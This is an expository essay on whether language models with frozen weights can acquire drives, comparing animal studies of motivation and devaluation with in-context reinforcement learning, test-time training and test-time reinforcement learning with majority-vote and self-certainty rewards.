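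Rats do not always act on a change in motivation without new experience. Robinson and Berridge note that in some earlier experiments, rats that were short of sodium for the first time did not perform an action that would have brought them salt until they had tasted salt in that state. Other researchers gave rats an aversion to sugar water and found that they kept pressing a lever for it until they had tasted it again. Cues can apparently become more or less attractive at once, while deliberate actions sometimes change only after a little new experience. This weakens the case for testing without learning, because a subject that needs such experience will seem indifferent to a change in value until it has had it.

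### A learned value and the state of the body

Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009) expressed this kind of result in equations in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*. Incentive salience is the quality that makes a reward, or a cue for it, attractive and hard to ignore. They also call it "wanting", in quotation marks, to distinguish it from a considered wish for the reward.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the value of a cue is a summary of the rewards that followed it in the past. Zhang and colleagues add a factor κ (the Greek letter kappa) for the present state of the body:

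"wanting" = r̃(r, κ) + γV′

Here r is the learned value of the reward that the cue predicts, V′ is the value of whatever comes after that reward, and γ is the same discount on later reward as in Q-learning. The function r̃ either multiplies r by κ (κ × r) or adds the natural logarithm of κ to r (r + ln κ). κ is 1 when the body is in the same state as during learning, higher when an appetite has grown, and between 0 and 1 when the animal has had enough. When κ is 1, both versions equal r.

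Suppose training has given the salt lever a value of −1.3 and nothing of value follows the taste, so V′ is 0. If sodium depletion raises κ to 5, the additive version gives the lever a new value of −1.3 + ln 5 = −1.3 + 1.61 = +0.31, so the lever becomes attractive.

| κ | Additive: −1.3 + ln κ | Multiplicative: −1.3 × κ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.30 | −1.30 |
| 2 | −0.61 | −2.60 |
| 4 | +0.09 | −5.20 |
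| 5 | +0.31 | −6.50 |

The multiplicative version cannot turn a negative value into a positive one, because κ is always above zero. Under this version, the rats would avoid the lever more as their need for salt grew. It suits changes that only strengthen or weaken an existing attraction, such as the growing appeal of food to a hungry animal.

A negative κ would reverse the sign of the options' values, but also their order. If a weak salt solution is worth −0.5 and a strong one −1.3, multiplying both by −1 makes the strong one better, at +1.3 against +0.5. Adding 1.61 instead gives +1.11 for the weak one and +0.31 for the strong one, so the weak one remains the better choice. Zhang and colleagues consider the additive result more realistic.

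In both versions, the learned value stays at −1.3. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a "firewall" between motivation and learning. When the body recovers and κ returns to 1, the lever should repel the rat again without relearning, and Robinson and Berridge saw a partial return of this kind. The figures are only illustrations, and the model does not predict how much a given shortage of sodium will raise κ. Zhang and colleagues also leave open how an appetite is tied to its own cues, so that a lack of sodium changes the rat's response to the salt lever and not to the sugar lever.

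Another weakness of the salt experiments is that "wanting" and liking rose together, so Zhang and colleagues also describe an experiment with amphetamine. Rats learned that one cue led to a second, which led to sugar. The researchers gave some of them repeated large doses of amphetamine, which make the brain's dopamine system more reactive for a long time. They also tested rats with the drug in their system. Cells in the ventral pallidum, part of the brain's reward system, then responded more strongly to the second cue, just before the sugar arrived. This stronger response appeared from the first presentations in the new state, and the response to the sugar itself did not grow. These results suggest that "wanting" can rise without more pleasure or new learning about the cue.

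### Mice that cannot make dopamine

Further evidence for separating motivation from learning comes from mice whose genes prevent their brains from making dopamine. In *Distinguishing Whether Dopamine Regulates Liking, Wanting, and/or Learning About Rewards* (2005), Siobhan Robinson (not the Mike Robinson of the salt experiment), Sandstrom and colleagues tested such mice in a T-shaped maze with food in one arm. Mice without dopamine hardly move, so a mouse that stays put might not have learned where the food is or might simply be inactive. The researchers gave some of them caffeine, which makes them active without restoring dopamine.

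The mice did not seek the food in this condition. On a later test the researchers gave them L-dopa, which the brain turns into dopamine, and the mice went to the arm with the food. Blum, Thanos and colleagues (2015) write in *Dopamine in the Brain* that the mice must have learned where the food was during the earlier sessions on caffeine. Robinson and colleagues concluded that mice need dopamine to seek rewards, but not to like them or learn about them.

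This result is a problem for the reward theory of desire, which in mammals identifies desire with a dopamine signal that drives learning. If mice can learn about reward without dopamine and lack only the motivation to go and get it, the signal may matter more for pursuit than for learning. The result is less helpful for finding drives in a frozen network, because it shows learning without wanting and a frozen network would need the reverse. The mice also knew where the food was and were active enough to reach it, but did not seek it, so a language model's knowledge of which outcomes are good is weak evidence that it is motivated to bring them about.

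### A value network in use

In the 2026 talk *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, Butlin discusses AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program that acts on learned values after its training has ended. AlphaGo beat some of the world's best players at the board game Go. Its value network estimates how likely a position is to lead to a win. During a game, AlphaGo looks ahead to possible future positions, scores them with this network, and becomes more likely to play moves that lead to the better ones. It needs no reward signal or new learning to do this.

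Butlin's talk is about valenced experience, meaning conscious experience that feels good or bad, rather than drives. Butlin asks what a mental state must do, besides being conscious, to count as such an experience. Butlin proposes that the state must pick out something, such as a situation or an object, and motivate an action that treats it as good or bad, such as approaching or avoiding it. Someone who turns left at a junction only because of past conditioning does not evaluate the junction in this way. Butlin thinks that many states in AI systems are candidates and sees no reason to require that training with reward still be going on, though this does not amount to claiming that AlphaGo feels anything.

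Butlin points out that even during training, the reward for an output arrives too late to affect how a simple network processed the input that led to it. Removing the reward therefore removes a cause of future behaviour but leaves in place any evaluation that was guiding the present action.

In the talk, Butlin also considers networks that produce a separate value for each possible action, as the agent with the door and the button does. Butlin thinks these values seem more like feelings of motivation than valenced experiences, because they come at the end of the evaluation and do not feed into further thinking. They may therefore be the better candidates for a study of drives, and a network can also produce them with frozen weights.

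AlphaGo only partly fits the definition of a drive as a state that changes behaviour when an outcome's worth or availability changes. It responds to availability, because it searches for another route to victory when an opponent blocks one. But if winning became worthless, its value network would still give high scores to winning positions. In the terms of Zhang and colleagues, its κ is fixed at 1. An engineer could make the program choose low-scoring positions, and it would then play to lose, but nothing inside AlphaGo can make that change.

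### Plasticity and bodily state

Someone could accept all the animal evidence and still deny that it applies to frozen networks. Fresno and colleagues took the food away from their rats, but the rats' brains could still change with experience throughout the test. The researchers also altered the animals' bodies by filling their stomachs, depleting their sodium or giving them amphetamine. A frozen language model cannot learn as a rat's brain does, and it has no body to alter. If researchers cannot change its state, they may have no way to show that a stable preference is more than a habit.

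The rats' brains were plastic, but learning during the test does not explain what they did, which answers part of this objection. In the salt experiment, the rats approached the lever the first time they saw it in their new state, before the test could have taught them anything about it. In the experiment with two foods, the rats could learn only that neither lever worked any more, which gave them no reason to prefer one.

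A defender of the reward theory can reply that the capacity to learn is part of what makes something a desire, even when that capacity is not in use. The experiments cannot refute this, because every rat in them could learn. Blocking plasticity during the test would provide more direct evidence. If the rats still chose according to the food's current value, it would be hard to argue that their motivation depended on being able to learn at that moment.

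The objection about bodily state is harder to answer. Zhang and colleagues' model requires only that something can vary while the learned values stay fixed, and a frozen network meets that requirement because its internal activity changes with every word of the context while its weights stay the same. Suppose training had left the toy policy that chose between writing metaphors and sorting words with a main weight of −1.3, and it had a fixed second weight of 0.01 on any number printed in the context. It would choose metaphors with probability 0.21. Printing "161" would add 1.61, as a κ of 5 does, and raise the probability to 0.58. The arithmetic is the same as for the salt lever, but nobody would conclude from that alone that the toy policy wants to write metaphors.

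In experiments with people, researchers already devalue outcomes by telling participants that one of them is no longer desirable, for example because a currency has lost its value. De Wit and colleagues call this instructed devaluation. Participants who then stop working for that outcome count as goal-directed, although nothing has happened to their bodies. A researcher could likewise tell a language model that the result of a task no longer matters to anyone.

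The comparison with the salt experiment is weaker, because the rats' need came from their bodies rather than from being told that salt was now worth having, and evolution had linked that need to a salty taste. Telling a model that an outcome is worthless is close to telling it what to do, and a model trained to follow instructions might comply without any drive. Researchers would also struggle to find a state that was new to the model, since its training text describes people in almost every kind of need.

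Artificial systems can have internal needs in a more literal sense. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* describes a simulated agent with an explicit drive function, which tracks how far its sodium level has moved from a set point. Researchers can change the internal state of such an agent directly, without describing the change in words. Language models do not normally have such a variable, so a researcher would have to change an outcome's value through the context, without also telling the model how to respond.

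## The view that the context is itself a live reward channel

Researchers can put both rewards and changes in an outcome's value into the context. On this view, freezing the weights stops rewards from updating them, but rewards can still affect the model's behavior, because the model can use the scores of its earlier attempts to adjust its next one.

The frozen agent with the door and the button went on pressing a dead button. Suppose its engineers had instead kept the estimate for the button in the network's activity, which changes at every step, and had fixed the weights so that after each press

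new estimate = 0.5 × old estimate + 0.5 × reward

This update equals old estimate + 0.5 × (reward − old estimate), so it adds half the error to the old estimate. Three presses that each earn 10 raise the estimate from 0 to 5, then 7.5, then 8.75. If the engineers then disconnect the button, three more presses lower the estimate to 4.38, 2.19 and 1.09. The agent has learned to expect a reward and then learned to stop expecting it, while both weights have stayed at 0.5.

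Each error changes what this agent predicts next time, so it looks like an exception among frozen networks, in which Arpaly and Schroeder's theory seemed to rule out desires.

### Recurrent networks that learn in their activity

Training can find such weights without engineers choosing them by hand. Two groups showed this in 2016 with recurrent networks, which carry a pattern of activity, called the hidden state, from one step to the next. In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) gave their network its last action, the reward for that action and its current observation. The network kept its hidden state across several attempts at the same task, but the state was reset when a new task began. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm slowly adjusted the weights to increase the total reward over all the attempts at a task. Because the tasks kept changing, no fixed response could do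 well, so training favoured weights that let the network learn which actions were rewarded in the current task. Researchers call this meta-reinforcement learning.

One of the tasks was the multi-armed bandit, a row of slot machines that pay out with different, unknown probabilities. With ten machines and 100 pulls, random choice earned 49.9 payouts on average, the trained network earned 83.5, and the Gittins index, a mathematically derived strategy for such problems, earned 82.8. With 50 machines and 500 pulls, the network earned only 438.9, compared with 463.7 for the Gittins index. Duan and colleagues then trained the same kind of network to copy the Gittins strategy, and it did as well as the strategy on new problems. The shortfall therefore came from the slow outer training, not from a limit on what a network can learn through its activity while its weights stay fixed.

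Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, trained a network of 48 units on 20,000 two-armed bandits, then set the learning rate to zero and tested it on 300 new ones. It beat two standard bandit algorithms but not the Gittins index. When the researchers removed only the reward from the network's inputs, it performed at chance. It still received its own past actions, so this control shows that its improvement depended on the rewards.

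### The same idea in the brain

Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick (2018), in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, proposed that brains learn in the same two ways. Over many tasks, dopamine adjusts the connections in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, until its activity can itself carry out fast learning. They modelled an experiment from the 1940s in which monkeys saw the same two unfamiliar objects six times, getting food if they chose the right one, and then saw a new pair. After enough pairs, the monkeys guessed on the first trial and chose the right object from then on. A network with frozen weights learned in much the same way with images it had never seen.

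In another simulation, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick (2018) estimated how quickly a frozen network adjusted its choices to new payoffs. Its effective learning rate was orders of magnitude higher than the 0.00005 that the outer algorithm had used to train its weights. Like people, it also learned faster when the payoffs changed often.

Hattori, Hedrick and colleagues (2023) tested the proposal in mice in *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex*. Their experiment is close to the one missing from the devaluation studies, in which researchers block plasticity during the test. The mice licked to the left or right for water, and the better side changed without warning every 60 to 80 trials. The researchers used light to activate a protein that stops connections between neurons from strengthening. Five mice learned to follow the rewards more slowly when the researchers did this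 in their orbitofrontal cortex throughout 30 training sessions, but the researchers found no change in how five expert mice used recent rewards under the same treatment. Silencing the region's activity before a choice did largely remove the influence of past rewards on that choice.

The expert mice could apparently keep learning from reward without strengthening these connections. But Hattori and colleagues blocked only one form of plasticity in one region, and they acknowledge that other forms may have contributed. With only five mice, the experiment could also have missed a small effect. *Meta-learning is expressed through altered prefrontal cortical dynamics* reports recordings from a neighbouring part of the prefrontal cortex that fit the proposal, but that study did not examine the connections directly.

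### Training on records of learning

Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, produced a similar ability in a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. They ran ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms on many separate tasks and recorded every attempt, from the clumsy first ones to the skilled last ones. They then trained the transformer to predict the next action in these records. Because behaviour improves over each record, good predictions require the network to model how a learner would improve on the attempts in its context.

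In one test, the transformer moved around a dark nine-by-nine grid, looking for an invisible key and then an invisible door. It got a reward of 1 for finding each. Training had covered fewer than 2,000 of the 6,561 possible arrangements of key and door. Over repeated attempts with fixed weights, the transformer came close to the best possible score on arrangements that were mostly new to it. In a bandit test, the even-numbered arms usually gave the most reward, whereas the odd-numbered arms usually had during training. The transformer learned to choose the even ones, which a fixed preference from training could not have produced.

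Laskin and colleagues also trained a transformer only on records of expert play, and in most settings it failed to explore or learn. When they gave each network a record of mediocre play to start from, the expert-trained one stayed at about that level, while the one trained on records of learning improved until it was nearly optimal. That network learned well only when its context held two to four whole attempts, presumably because a shorter record shows little improvement.

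*Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that many researchers infer from such results that the network must be carrying out some kind of reinforcement learning as it processes its context. They reason that if the new tasks differ drastically from the training tasks, memory of the training tasks can't explain the improvement.

This transformer is a hard case for Butlin, who holds that a network that merely copies a reinforcement learner has no goals. The transformer learned by copying, but it copied the process of learning and could then adjust to rewards in tasks that the original learners had never faced. That process seems to meet Butlin's condition that learning be sensitive to instrumental value. Whether the transformer has goals depends on whether changes in a network's activity can count as learning.

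Both methods are now part of the field's history. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning (2026)* traces the work from Duan and colleagues' network to DeepMind's Adaptive Agent. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning (2025)* groups the methods by whether the first stage of training uses supervised or reinforcement learning, and calls the rise in performance as the context fills "in-context improvement". More recent work has looked for the same improvement in general language models.

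### Attempt, score and next attempt

Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Is Enough*, used a simple loop:

1. The model attempts a task.
2. A program or another prompt gives the attempt a numerical score.
3. The researchers add the attempt and its score to the context, with the word "Reward" before the number.
4. The model tries again with its earlier attempts and their scores in view.

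The model also received an instruction each round. In the main version, the instructions alternated between giving a completely different answer and giving one that would earn more reward. In a second version, the model chose between the two.

In the Game of 24, the model had to combine four numbers to make 24. From 4, 9, 10 and 13, for instance, it could make 4 × (9 − (13 − 10)). In the writing task, it had to write four paragraphs that each ended with a given, unrelated sentence. ScienceWorld simulates school science experiments in text and awards up to 100 points per task. Song and colleagues also used HMMT, a difficult mathematics competition for high-school students.

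They compared the loop with three other methods that use repeated attempts. Best-of-N generates many answers and keeps the best. In Self-Refine, the model criticises and revises its own answer. In Reflexion, the model writes a reflection on each attempt and reads it before trying again.

| Task | Model | Source of the reward | With past rewards | Other methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | GPT-4.1 | The same model | 90% solved at least once in 50 attempts | 44% to 49% |
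| Writing | GPT-4.1 | The same model | Preferred to Reflexion in 59% of comparisons, to Self-Refine in 86% and to Best-of-N in 94% | – |
| ScienceWorld | GPT-4.1 mini | The simulation | 88 points | 74 to 83 points |
| HMMT | Qwen3-32B | A separate scoring model | 33% solved | 17% to 23% |

However, when Qwen3-32B reasoned at length before answering, Self-Refine scored slightly higher than the loop on AIME, another mathematics competition (83% against 80%).

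Song and colleagues then removed parts of the method. Performance dropped when they set every reward to 0 and when they showed the model only its last three attempts. It dropped considerably when they left out the rewards and just asked for a different answer each time, so the gains did not come only from trying many answers and keeping the best. But these tests don't isolate the effect of the reward, because zeros signal that every attempt failed, and the version without rewards also used a different instruction. In a more controlled comparison, Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, found that flipping, randomizing or removing the rewards barely changed how much performance improved.

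Song and colleagues' best evidence that the score matters comes from a task that gave the model almost no other information. GPT-4.1 mini saw the titles of 30 scientific papers published after its training data ended and had to write their abstracts. The reward measured how much of the real abstract's wording its version contained, from 0 to 1. The loop reached 0.59 after 200 rounds, compared with 0.44 for the best of 1,024 separate attempts, 0.45 for Self-Refine and 0.46 for Reflexion. This score doesn't penalise extra words, so the model may have gained partly by writing longer abstracts. It would still have been learning from the reward, but that would be less impressive than recovering the hidden text.

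The researchers also gave Qwen3-32B pairs of prompts that differed only in the rewards attached to earlier attempts. They measured how strongly its attention heads, the parts that determine which earlier text the network uses, responded to each attempt. In 597 of 2,048 heads, attention varied with the reward, compared with about 102 expected by chance. Some heads attended more to successes and others more to failures. This shows that the rewards affect the network's internal processing, but not that they control what it writes.

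### When the model scores itself

In the Game of 24, GPT-4.1 produced its own rewards. After each step, it used a separate prompt to rate whether the remaining numbers could still make 24, with 3 for sure, 1 for likely and 0 for impossible. It got no outside information about whether it was right, so the method works only if the model is better at judging answers than producing them.

This resembles an animal's situation more than a trainer's score does, because an animal's own brain registers the reward. But the researchers chose the standard and wrote it into the scoring prompt. The model could apply that standard without caring about making 24, so its success doesn't show that it cared.

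*TR-ICRL* (Jiang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) bases its rewards on a vote instead of a scoring prompt. The method finds problems similar to the one at hand, has the model answer each several times, and treats the most common answer as correct. It then tells the model whether each answer matched and asks it to review its reasoning. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 7.9% to 18.8%, though the similar problems and written reviews may have helped as much as the rewards. Performance declined in the later rounds as the context filled up, and on one set of mathematics problems Qwen3-8B was below its starting level by the tenth round. This decline could be a serious obstacle for an experiment that needs hundreds of rewarded choices in one context.

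### Trained to learn, or only prompted to

The networks of Duan, Laskin and their colleagues were trained to learn from their own history. Song and colleagues instead prompted general language models, hypothesising that these models could already do this. They call their evidence a "duck test", meaning that the models' behaviour looks like reinforcement learning in enough ways that it probably is. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models (2026)* presents their result but calls it "(apparent) reinforcement learning". The caution seems justified, since Laskin and colleagues' expert-trained network shows that a transformer can imitate skilled behaviour without being able to learn from reward.

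Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, trained a language model for the purpose. The model had up to three attempts at each task and wrote a reflection after each failure. During training, an attempt earned credit for what came after it:

credit = reward of this attempt + 0.6 × reward of the next + 0.36 × reward of the one after

A first attempt that earned nothing but showed how to earn 10 on the second therefore received a credit of 6. Ordinary training would have given it 0, leaving the exploration unrewarded. In tests with frozen weights, the model outperformed the same model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning by 11 percentage points on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, 14 on Minesweeper and 19 on a simulated shopping website.

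Prompting alone did very little for this model. Before the training, it solved 12.9% of the Sokoban puzzles within three independent attempts and 12.1% when it could reflect on its failures between attempts. This model has only four billion weights, and Song and colleagues' larger models clearly benefited more from their earlier attempts. Still, finding that a specially trained network learns from reward in its context is not evidence that a general language model does.

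The distinction is less clear for the newest models, because developers often train them with reinforcement learning on tasks with many steps. This training may teach a model to learn within a task, even if nobody intended that.

### Acquisition and extinction inside one context

If the channel works, researchers could study how a preference forms without changing the model's weights. Suppose a model repeatedly chooses between sorting words and writing metaphors. For the first 50 rounds neither choice earns points, for the next 50 sorting does, and then the points stop. If the model sorts increasingly often while the points last and then gradually goes back to metaphors, a single context contains the acquisition, strengthening and extinction of a preference.

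The researcher could then clear the context and repeat the experiment from exactly the same starting point, which is impossible with an animal. A second copy of the model could serve as a yoked control, getting the same points at the same moments as the first, whatever it chooses. *Meta-TTL (2026)* already uses a similar reset with language agents. It returns the task to its initial state before each attempt and rewrites the agent's prompt afterward, so any improvement has to come from the agent.

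Extinction inside a context may resemble extinction in animals. In *Attention as Conditioning*, Qiao (2025) trained small networks to link cues with outcomes in their context, then put them through classic conditioning procedures. In a network with standard transformer attention, presenting a cue without its outcome reduced the response by 94%. When Qiao trained the link in one setting, extinguished it in another and returned to the first, much of the response came back. Animal researchers call this renewal, and Qiao measured it at about 39% to 44%. The original pairing was still in the context, so extinction had suppressed the link without erasing it. But the outcomes in these experiments were not rewards, so the results show how associations can fade and return and don't show drives.

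Whatever a model acquires in this way disappears when someone clears the context, whereas a drive is a lasting state. After a reset, the model could not show savings, the faster relearning that animals show after extinction, because nothing from the first round would be left. A researcher could save the text and restore it later, but pasting it into a fresh copy of the model would give that copy the same preference, even though it had never made the choices or earned the points. Because the preference can be transferred as text, it is very unlike an animal's appetite.

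A model may also improve simply because it is following instructions. Song and colleagues ended one of their instructions by asking the model to "try your best to produce a response that can achieve higher rewards". They also tested a version with no such instruction, but did not list it among the best-performing versions. Even that version contained the word "Reward", and language models are trained on a great deal of text about what people do to get rewards.

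The recurrent networks of 2016 avoid this problem because they received the reward as a number with no label or instruction. But their training had already made them pursue that number. During the test they learned which arm to pull to get it, and it is doubtful that learning a new way to pursue an existing goal counts as acquiring a drive.

Without the label, a language model has no reason to want more of an unexplained number. Researchers could instead use something the model already seems to prefer without being told to, such as avoiding tedious work. They could have it choose between two meaningless symbols, give it fewer words to sort when it picks one of them, and see whether it comes to choose that symbol without being told about the connection.

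## The view that acquiring a drive can only be studied where weights change

On the fourth view, researchers can see a drive form, strengthen or fade only if they let the model's weights change. Only a language model's weights carry over from one session to the next, so a preference that forms in the context is lost when the context ends. Fresno and colleagues' rats, by contrast, still knew which lever brought which food the day after their training ended.

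### Sutton's case for learning that never stops

This view has no single author. It combines the definition of a drive with researchers' arguments for continual learning, which are mostly about knowledge and skill. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, comes closest to holding it. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026), when an interviewer suggested that current assistants learn by storing memories about their users, Sutton replied, "Their weights never change." Khurram Javed, who runs a company with Sutton, added that new context changes a model's state but that the weights still need to update. He gave the example of people who lose their sense of where their limbs are. They can't walk at first, but over two or three years they learn to do it by watching their feet.

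In the interview *Richard Sutton* with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton called having a goal the essence of intelligence. He said that language models have no goals and don't change when something unexpected happens. Patel objected that a model working on a mathematics problem can notice a mistake and start again with another approach. Sutton did not accept this, but granted that in mathematics a model can have the goal of finding a proof.

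Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue that agents should live in streams of experience that last for years, because little carries over between today's short sessions. They also want "grounded" rewards, which come from an action's consequences, such as a change in a user's resting heart rate, and not from an expert's opinion of the action beforehand. The essay supports the claim that learning should outlast an episode, but not the fourth view's claim that it must happen in the weights, since a footnote allows an agent to adapt by any means, including in its context.

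### Notes that outlast a session

Text stored outside the network can outlast an episode too. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) counts an agent as learning continually if feedback updates the model's weights, the lasting state of the software around it, or both. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* similarly replies to Sutton that continual learning can be a property of a whole system, even if the language model inside it stays fixed. *Learning on the Job* (2026) reports that agents with frozen weights can learn by storing their experience, using the feedback they get in ordinary work. The stored experience was still useful when the researchers gave it to different models.

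The fact that another model can use such a store doesn't rule out the store holding a drive, because researchers can copy weights too. Sutton expects people to copy trained robots instead of training each one from scratch. A more important difference is that notes only work through dispositions the model already has, while changing the weights can change those dispositions. In the toy policy from the first section, the same printed score could raise or lower the probability of metaphors, depending on a weight that earlier training had set. A model with a notebook might acquire a lasting preference as a system, but a researcher who wants to know whether the network has acquired one needs to change the network.

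### Test-time training, step by step

Test-time training does this while the model is in use. A test input arrives without a correct answer, as *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)* (2024) points out, so the model needs an exercise that it can mark using the input alone. For a language model, the obvious exercise is to predict each next token of the text it is reading. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, use this procedure:

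1. The model starts from the weights that its main training produced.
2. It reads about 1,000 tokens and predicts each one from those before it.
3. The program computes the loss, which is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next.
4. It moves some of the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.
5. The model reads the next 1,000 tokens with the new weights. When a new text begins, the weights go back to their starting values.

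In symbols, the fourth step is W ← W − η∇ℓ(W), where W is the weights that can change, ℓ is the loss and η is the learning rate. A transformer is a stack of blocks, each with an attention layer and an MLP layer. The MLP layer processes each token separately. Tandon and colleagues update only the MLP layers in the last quarter of the blocks, and they add a second, fixed MLP layer to each of these blocks to preserve what the model has already learned. An outer round of training sets the starting weights so that these small steps will help, much as the outer algorithm did for Duan and colleagues' recurrent network.

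Saka (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?*, tried a simpler version on existing models with no special preparation. The model predicted 128 tokens at a time, updated its weights once after each chunk, and returned to its original weights for the next document. Qwen3-1.7B's loss fell on all 98 test books, by about 7% on average, although the trainable weights changed by only 0.19%. The improvement came from picking up each book's style and vocabulary. On eight benchmarks, the frozen model lost between 6 and 50 points when it could see only the end of a document, and updating the weights on the whole document first recovered none of those points.

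### Learning without reward

Suppose the toy policy is reading a text and gives the next word, "metaphors", a probability of 0.5. The gradient of −ln p is then −0.5, so with a learning rate of 0.5, θ rises by 0.25 and the probability rises to 0.56. A reward of 100 had the same effect in the first table, but here there was no reward. Test-time training lacks the (reward − baseline) factor of the policy-gradient update, so it makes whatever the text contains more likely.

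A model can learn during a test, changing its weights thousands of times, without receiving any reward. Sutton told Patel that next-token prediction isn't a goal, because the model's predictions don't influence which tokens arrive. This is a reason to doubt that such learning could amount to pursuing something.

Tandon and colleagues' method trains the model on what it writes as well as what it reads, once there is enough output to fill a batch. If the toy policy wrote "sorting", sorting would become more likely, whether or not anything good came of it. This strengthening through repetition is closer to how habits form. A researcher who offered such a model rewards and saw a preference grow might wrongly attribute all the growth to the rewards. A second copy that made the same choices without rewards would show how much of the growth came from repetition.

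### Memories that learn by gradient descent

Some networks have a part that is built to learn during use. Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, combine attention, which handles recent text, with a long-term memory that is itself a small network. As the model reads, gradient descent changes the weights of this memory. It learns to associate keys with values, roughly as an index associates a heading with a page. The basic update is

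S_t = η_t S_(t−1) − θ_t ∇ℓ(M_(t−1); x_t)

M_t = M_(t−1) + S_t

where M is the memory's weights, x_t is the new input and ℓ is the error in recalling the right value. Behrouz and colleagues call the gradient "surprise". The term η_t S_(t−1) carries some of the earlier surprise forward, so the memory also stores what comes just after a surprising event. A separate decay mechanism lets it forget.

In the simplest case, the memory is a single weight m, the error is (m − value)², and nothing carries over or decays. With θ = 0.25, each step moves m halfway to the value. If the value is 10 three times in a row, m goes from 0 to 5, 7.5 and 8.75. These numbers match those in the previous section, where the agent's weights stayed fixed and its activity held its estimate of reward, so the same arithmetic can count as changing weights or as changing activity. *Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language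 Models* (2026) treats both as "test-time memory", specific to one sequence, and distinguishes them from the model's slow weights, which stay fixed during use.

Saka's results suggest that the overlap goes beyond terminology. Some recent models replace most ordinary attention with a form that updates a memory by a rule of this kind. These models gained less than 1% from test-time training, apparently because they were already adapting in much the same way.

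If a network discards its new weights at the end of a text, whatever it has learned lasts no longer than a preference in the context. This is a problem for anyone who thinks weight changes matter in themselves. Surprise also differs from reward, because a disaster and a success can be equally surprising.

Most of the newest work aims to help models handle longer texts. *In-Place Test-Time Training* (2026) makes part of an existing model's MLP layers adaptable, and reports gains for a model with four billion weights on texts of up to 128,000 tokens. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) replaces the usual gradient steps at inference with a single calculated change to a small set of weights before the model starts its answer. *Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency in Test-Time Training* (2026) reports that its models found a hidden passkey over 90% of the time in texts eight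 times as long as their training texts. None of these methods uses reward during the test. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, also describes methods that give a model a "sleep" phase, which moves experience from its context into its long-term weights. That would meet the requirement that learning outlast the episode, though still without reward.

### A majority vote as reward

Test-time reinforcement learning does bring reward into the update. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, let a model train on test questions without giving it the answers:

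1. The model answers a question 64 times.
2. A program treats the most common answer as correct.
3. It takes 32 of the responses and gives each a reward of 1 if it matches the common answer and 0 if it doesn't.
4. A policy-gradient method compares each reward with the average for the group and updates the weights.

On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy rose from 12.9% to 40.2%. The model also improved on mathematics tests it had not trained on. Qwen2.5-7B, which is the same size but not specialised in mathematics, rose from 7.9% to 23.3%. TR-ICRL, which put the results of a similar vote into the context, raised Qwen2.5-7B only to 18.8%. The two methods differ in other ways, so the gap doesn't show that learning in the weights works better. However, only the change in the weights would remain after the context was cleared.

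Voting can produce mostly correct rewards even when the model is usually wrong. At the start of training on AIME, the vote picked the right answer only 37% of the time, but 92% of the rewards matched those an answer key would have given. Suppose a model gives ten wrong answers and only two of them agree. The vote wrongly rewards those two but correctly gives the other eight 0, so 80% of the rewards are correct.

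The method can also fail. Mistral-Nemo's score on AIME fell from 0.8% to 0%, and Zuo and colleagues found that improvements shrank as questions got harder. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a popular wrong answer is rewarded, becomes more common and then wins later votes more easily. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes this kind of error, where the model's most likely answer is wrong, from bad luck in a small sample.

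The main difficulty for a study of drives is that the vote rewards agreement. If researchers applied the vote to the toy policy when the policy chose metaphors 56% of the time, metaphors would win about four votes in five. Each win would make metaphors more likely, until the policy chose almost nothing else. This would turn a weak preference into a strong one, even though the model gained nothing from writing metaphors. The model also doesn't seek agreement in any obvious way, since it can't see its other answers while it writes.

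In an ordinary extinction procedure, an animal's response fades because its reward has stopped. The majority vote also rules this out, because some answer always wins and earns the reward. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses "extinction" differently, to mean that correct answers disappear because a wrong one holds the majority and keeps earning the reward.

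### The model's own certainty as reward

A model can also earn reward for confidence in its outputs. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) uses a measure called self-certainty, which compares the model's next-token probabilities with a uniform distribution over all possible tokens. *No Free Lunch* (2025) gives the formula as the average of D(U‖π) over the tokens in a response, where U is the uniform distribution, π is the model's probabilities and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

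With only two possible tokens, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give a self-certainty of 0. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) = 0.51. Swapping the two probabilities also gives 0.51, so the model gets the same reward whichever token it favours, even if only one of them is right.

Even so, a model trained only on this reward did as well at mathematical reasoning as one trained with correct answers, so confidence must be a fairly good guide to correctness, at least on those problems. But *Less Data Approximates More* (2026) warns that the reward may also strengthen confident mistakes. According to *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026), the reward can also lead to entropy collapse, in which a model's output loses its variety.

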